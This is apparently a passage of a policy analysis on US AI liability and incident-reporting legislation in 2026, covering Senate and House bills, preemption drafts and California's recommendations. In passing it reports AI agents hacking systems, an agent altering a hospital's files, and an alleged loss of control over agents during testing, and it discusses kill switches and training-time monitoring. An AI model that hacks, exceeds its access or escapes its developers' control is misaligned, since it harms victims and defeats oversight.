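Liability drew much more attention in the United States after the summer's incidents. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley argued for an "if you break it, you pay for it" principle, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes support from both parties for civil and criminal liability.

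Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Earlier incident reports would help prove this knowledge, because a developer that had already reported a break-in could hardly deny knowing that its agent could hack. The bill would probably not help the hospital's patient, because the agent had permission to change the files.

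She might get more help from the CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan released the draft on 7 October. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

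Mandatory reports probably did little to produce these bills. The summer's disclosures came from the victim and the developers, and outsiders found other incidents. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software library, that involved hundreds of packages. California had not required a report of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's notice to EU authorities was not public. When the Senate held its hearing, the first annual summary under SB 53 was still three months away.

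Voluntary disclosure has been more useful under existing law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own accounts, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Based on the state's investigation, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the company had not published.

Even an investigation may not get a state the information it wants. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A reporting law that required companies to answer follow-up questions could have prevented some of this dispute.

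The demand for liability also predates the 2026 incidents. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, the month California enacted SB 53. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals sue their developers. It followed the suicides of at least two teenagers who had talked to chatbots, and their families' lawsuits. The 2026 incidents probably drew attention to a different danger and won over more legislators.

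### Federal bills that would replace state laws

Other members of Congress were working on national reporting rules that would override state laws. An earlier, blunter attempt at preemption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a narrower plan, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate models when companies deploy them and afterwards. DLA Piper concludes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft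 could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would also reach two other California laws, on training data and watermarking.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill cannot have originated with the incident, because the June draft already covered frontier developers. The sponsors promise uniform national standards for incident reporting, audits and transparency in their summary, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

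Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would preempt only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which may improve the bill's chances.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A Senate draft led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the text of the Senate draft had not been published by mid-September.

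| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on existing claims |
|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Laws on developing models, including the three frontier laws, AB 2013 on training data and parts of SB 942 on watermarking | Common-law remedies and general state laws survive |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | State frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, judging by its stated aim | Not covered in the sponsors' summary |
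| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is rewriting it | Only less stringent state AI laws | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Not reported |
| Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws, not yet specified | Not reported |

Section 121 of the June draft protects common-law remedies, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The patient could therefore still sue for negligence. California's case against OpenAI would probably survive too, because it relies on general state laws.

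Rhode Island's liability bill is harder to classify because it is written for AI, rather than as a general law, and would create a new statutory remedy. It would probably still cover the hospital's agent, which was already in use. But if a model caused harm during a test, as in the Hugging Face breach, the developer could argue that the state was regulating development. Even the negligence claim could be preempted by federal law, since the court in *Geier* found a conflict despite a clause preserving such claims.

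More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption from the June plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also objected to the preemption. He called the plan the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. He later described Anthropic's draft as "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

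Trahan's revision would answer much of this objection, but courts would still have to compare laws that are stricter in different ways. For example, a state might set a shorter deadline than the federal law but cover fewer incidents. Courts would find it even harder to decide whether a liability rule is stricter than a reporting duty.

The Senate draft comes closest to a liability rule. Victims might gain more than they lost if they could sue a developer for breaking its duty of care. But if only the government could enforce that duty, they would gain little and could lose any state AI law that helped them.

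Congress can combine preemption with liability rules as well as reporting duties. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws but also let claimants sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. States could still pass stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

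### California's recommendations of November 2026

California has returned to parts of SB 1047. In September 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to its AI safety laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November, the day the attorney general sued OpenAI. The report has no legal force unless the legislature acts on it.

The agencies want the state to license independent auditors and to be able to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. They would also widen incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every shutdown order and that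 auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. This would help ensure that someone looks for the cause of a serious incident.

None of these accounts mentions a new liability rule. Audits, a kill switch and broader reporting have all been revived from SB 1047, but liability apparently has not. This is perhaps the best Californian evidence for the argument that reporting laws delay liability rules. A simpler explanation is that the agencies may just have answered Newsom's questions, which were about safety evaluators, shutdowns and reporting.

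According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training, as well as tests for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. These measures would help prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but they too would leave open who pays for the damage.

### Why cause and effect remain uncertain

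Opposition from AI companies can defeat liability bills and also make reporting laws attractive as a compromise. A long wait for liability rules would then often follow a reporting law without being caused by it. SB 1047 failed before SB 53 existed, and EU governments might have rejected the AI Liability Directive even without the AI Act.

A liability law passed in 2027 would not settle whether reporting laws bring liability rules closer, either. The disclosures of 2026 might have helped it pass, but so might other events, such as the attorney general's lawsuit and the elections. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of the voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Data-breach laws leave the same doubt, because California adopted fixed damages only after a ballot campaign.

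Researchers could eventually compare how many liability bills pass in states that adopt reporting laws at different times. Only three states have adopted such laws so far, and their politics are broadly similar, so the comparison would be weak.

### Three checks for a reporting law

Legislators can write a good reporting law without resolving this dispute. They can reduce the risk that the law delays liability rules by preserving existing legal claims, setting a date for reviewing liability, and collecting data for use in that review and in court.

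| Law or proposal | Does it preserve existing claims? | Does it set a date for reviewing liability? | Is its data usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, expressly | No | Barely: brief, confidential reports and an anonymised summary |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, but a separate review of product liability is due by December 2030 | Partly: detailed reports, but no duty to publish them |
| June House draft | Mostly, though it displaces some state statutes | None reported, though preemption ends after three years unless renewed | Depends on what the reports must contain |
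| California's 2026 recommendations | No change reported | None reported | Better for officials, with little reported for claimants |

A clause saying that a federal act does not affect liability claims is not enough to preserve them. The act should also state that its safety standards are a minimum and that states may require more care through their courts. This would make it harder for a developer to use the argument that succeeded in *Geier*.

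From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to consider each year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers need updating. This review does not cover compensation, but the legislature could ask the department to report by a fixed date, such as January 2029, on whether the victims of reported incidents had received any. The treaty on modified organisms shows that such a deadline can keep negotiators working even if they miss it by two years.

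The review would need different data from a lawsuit. To sue, the patient would need a notice and the agent's logs, while legislators would want to know the size of each loss, who bore it, whether insurance covered it, and whether the victim could identify the system responsible. A developer often won't know all of this within 48 hours, so the law would have to require a later update and perhaps let victims add their own information. If California only shortens its deadline, it could learn about the hospital's incident 13 days sooner without finding out who paid to rebuild the files.
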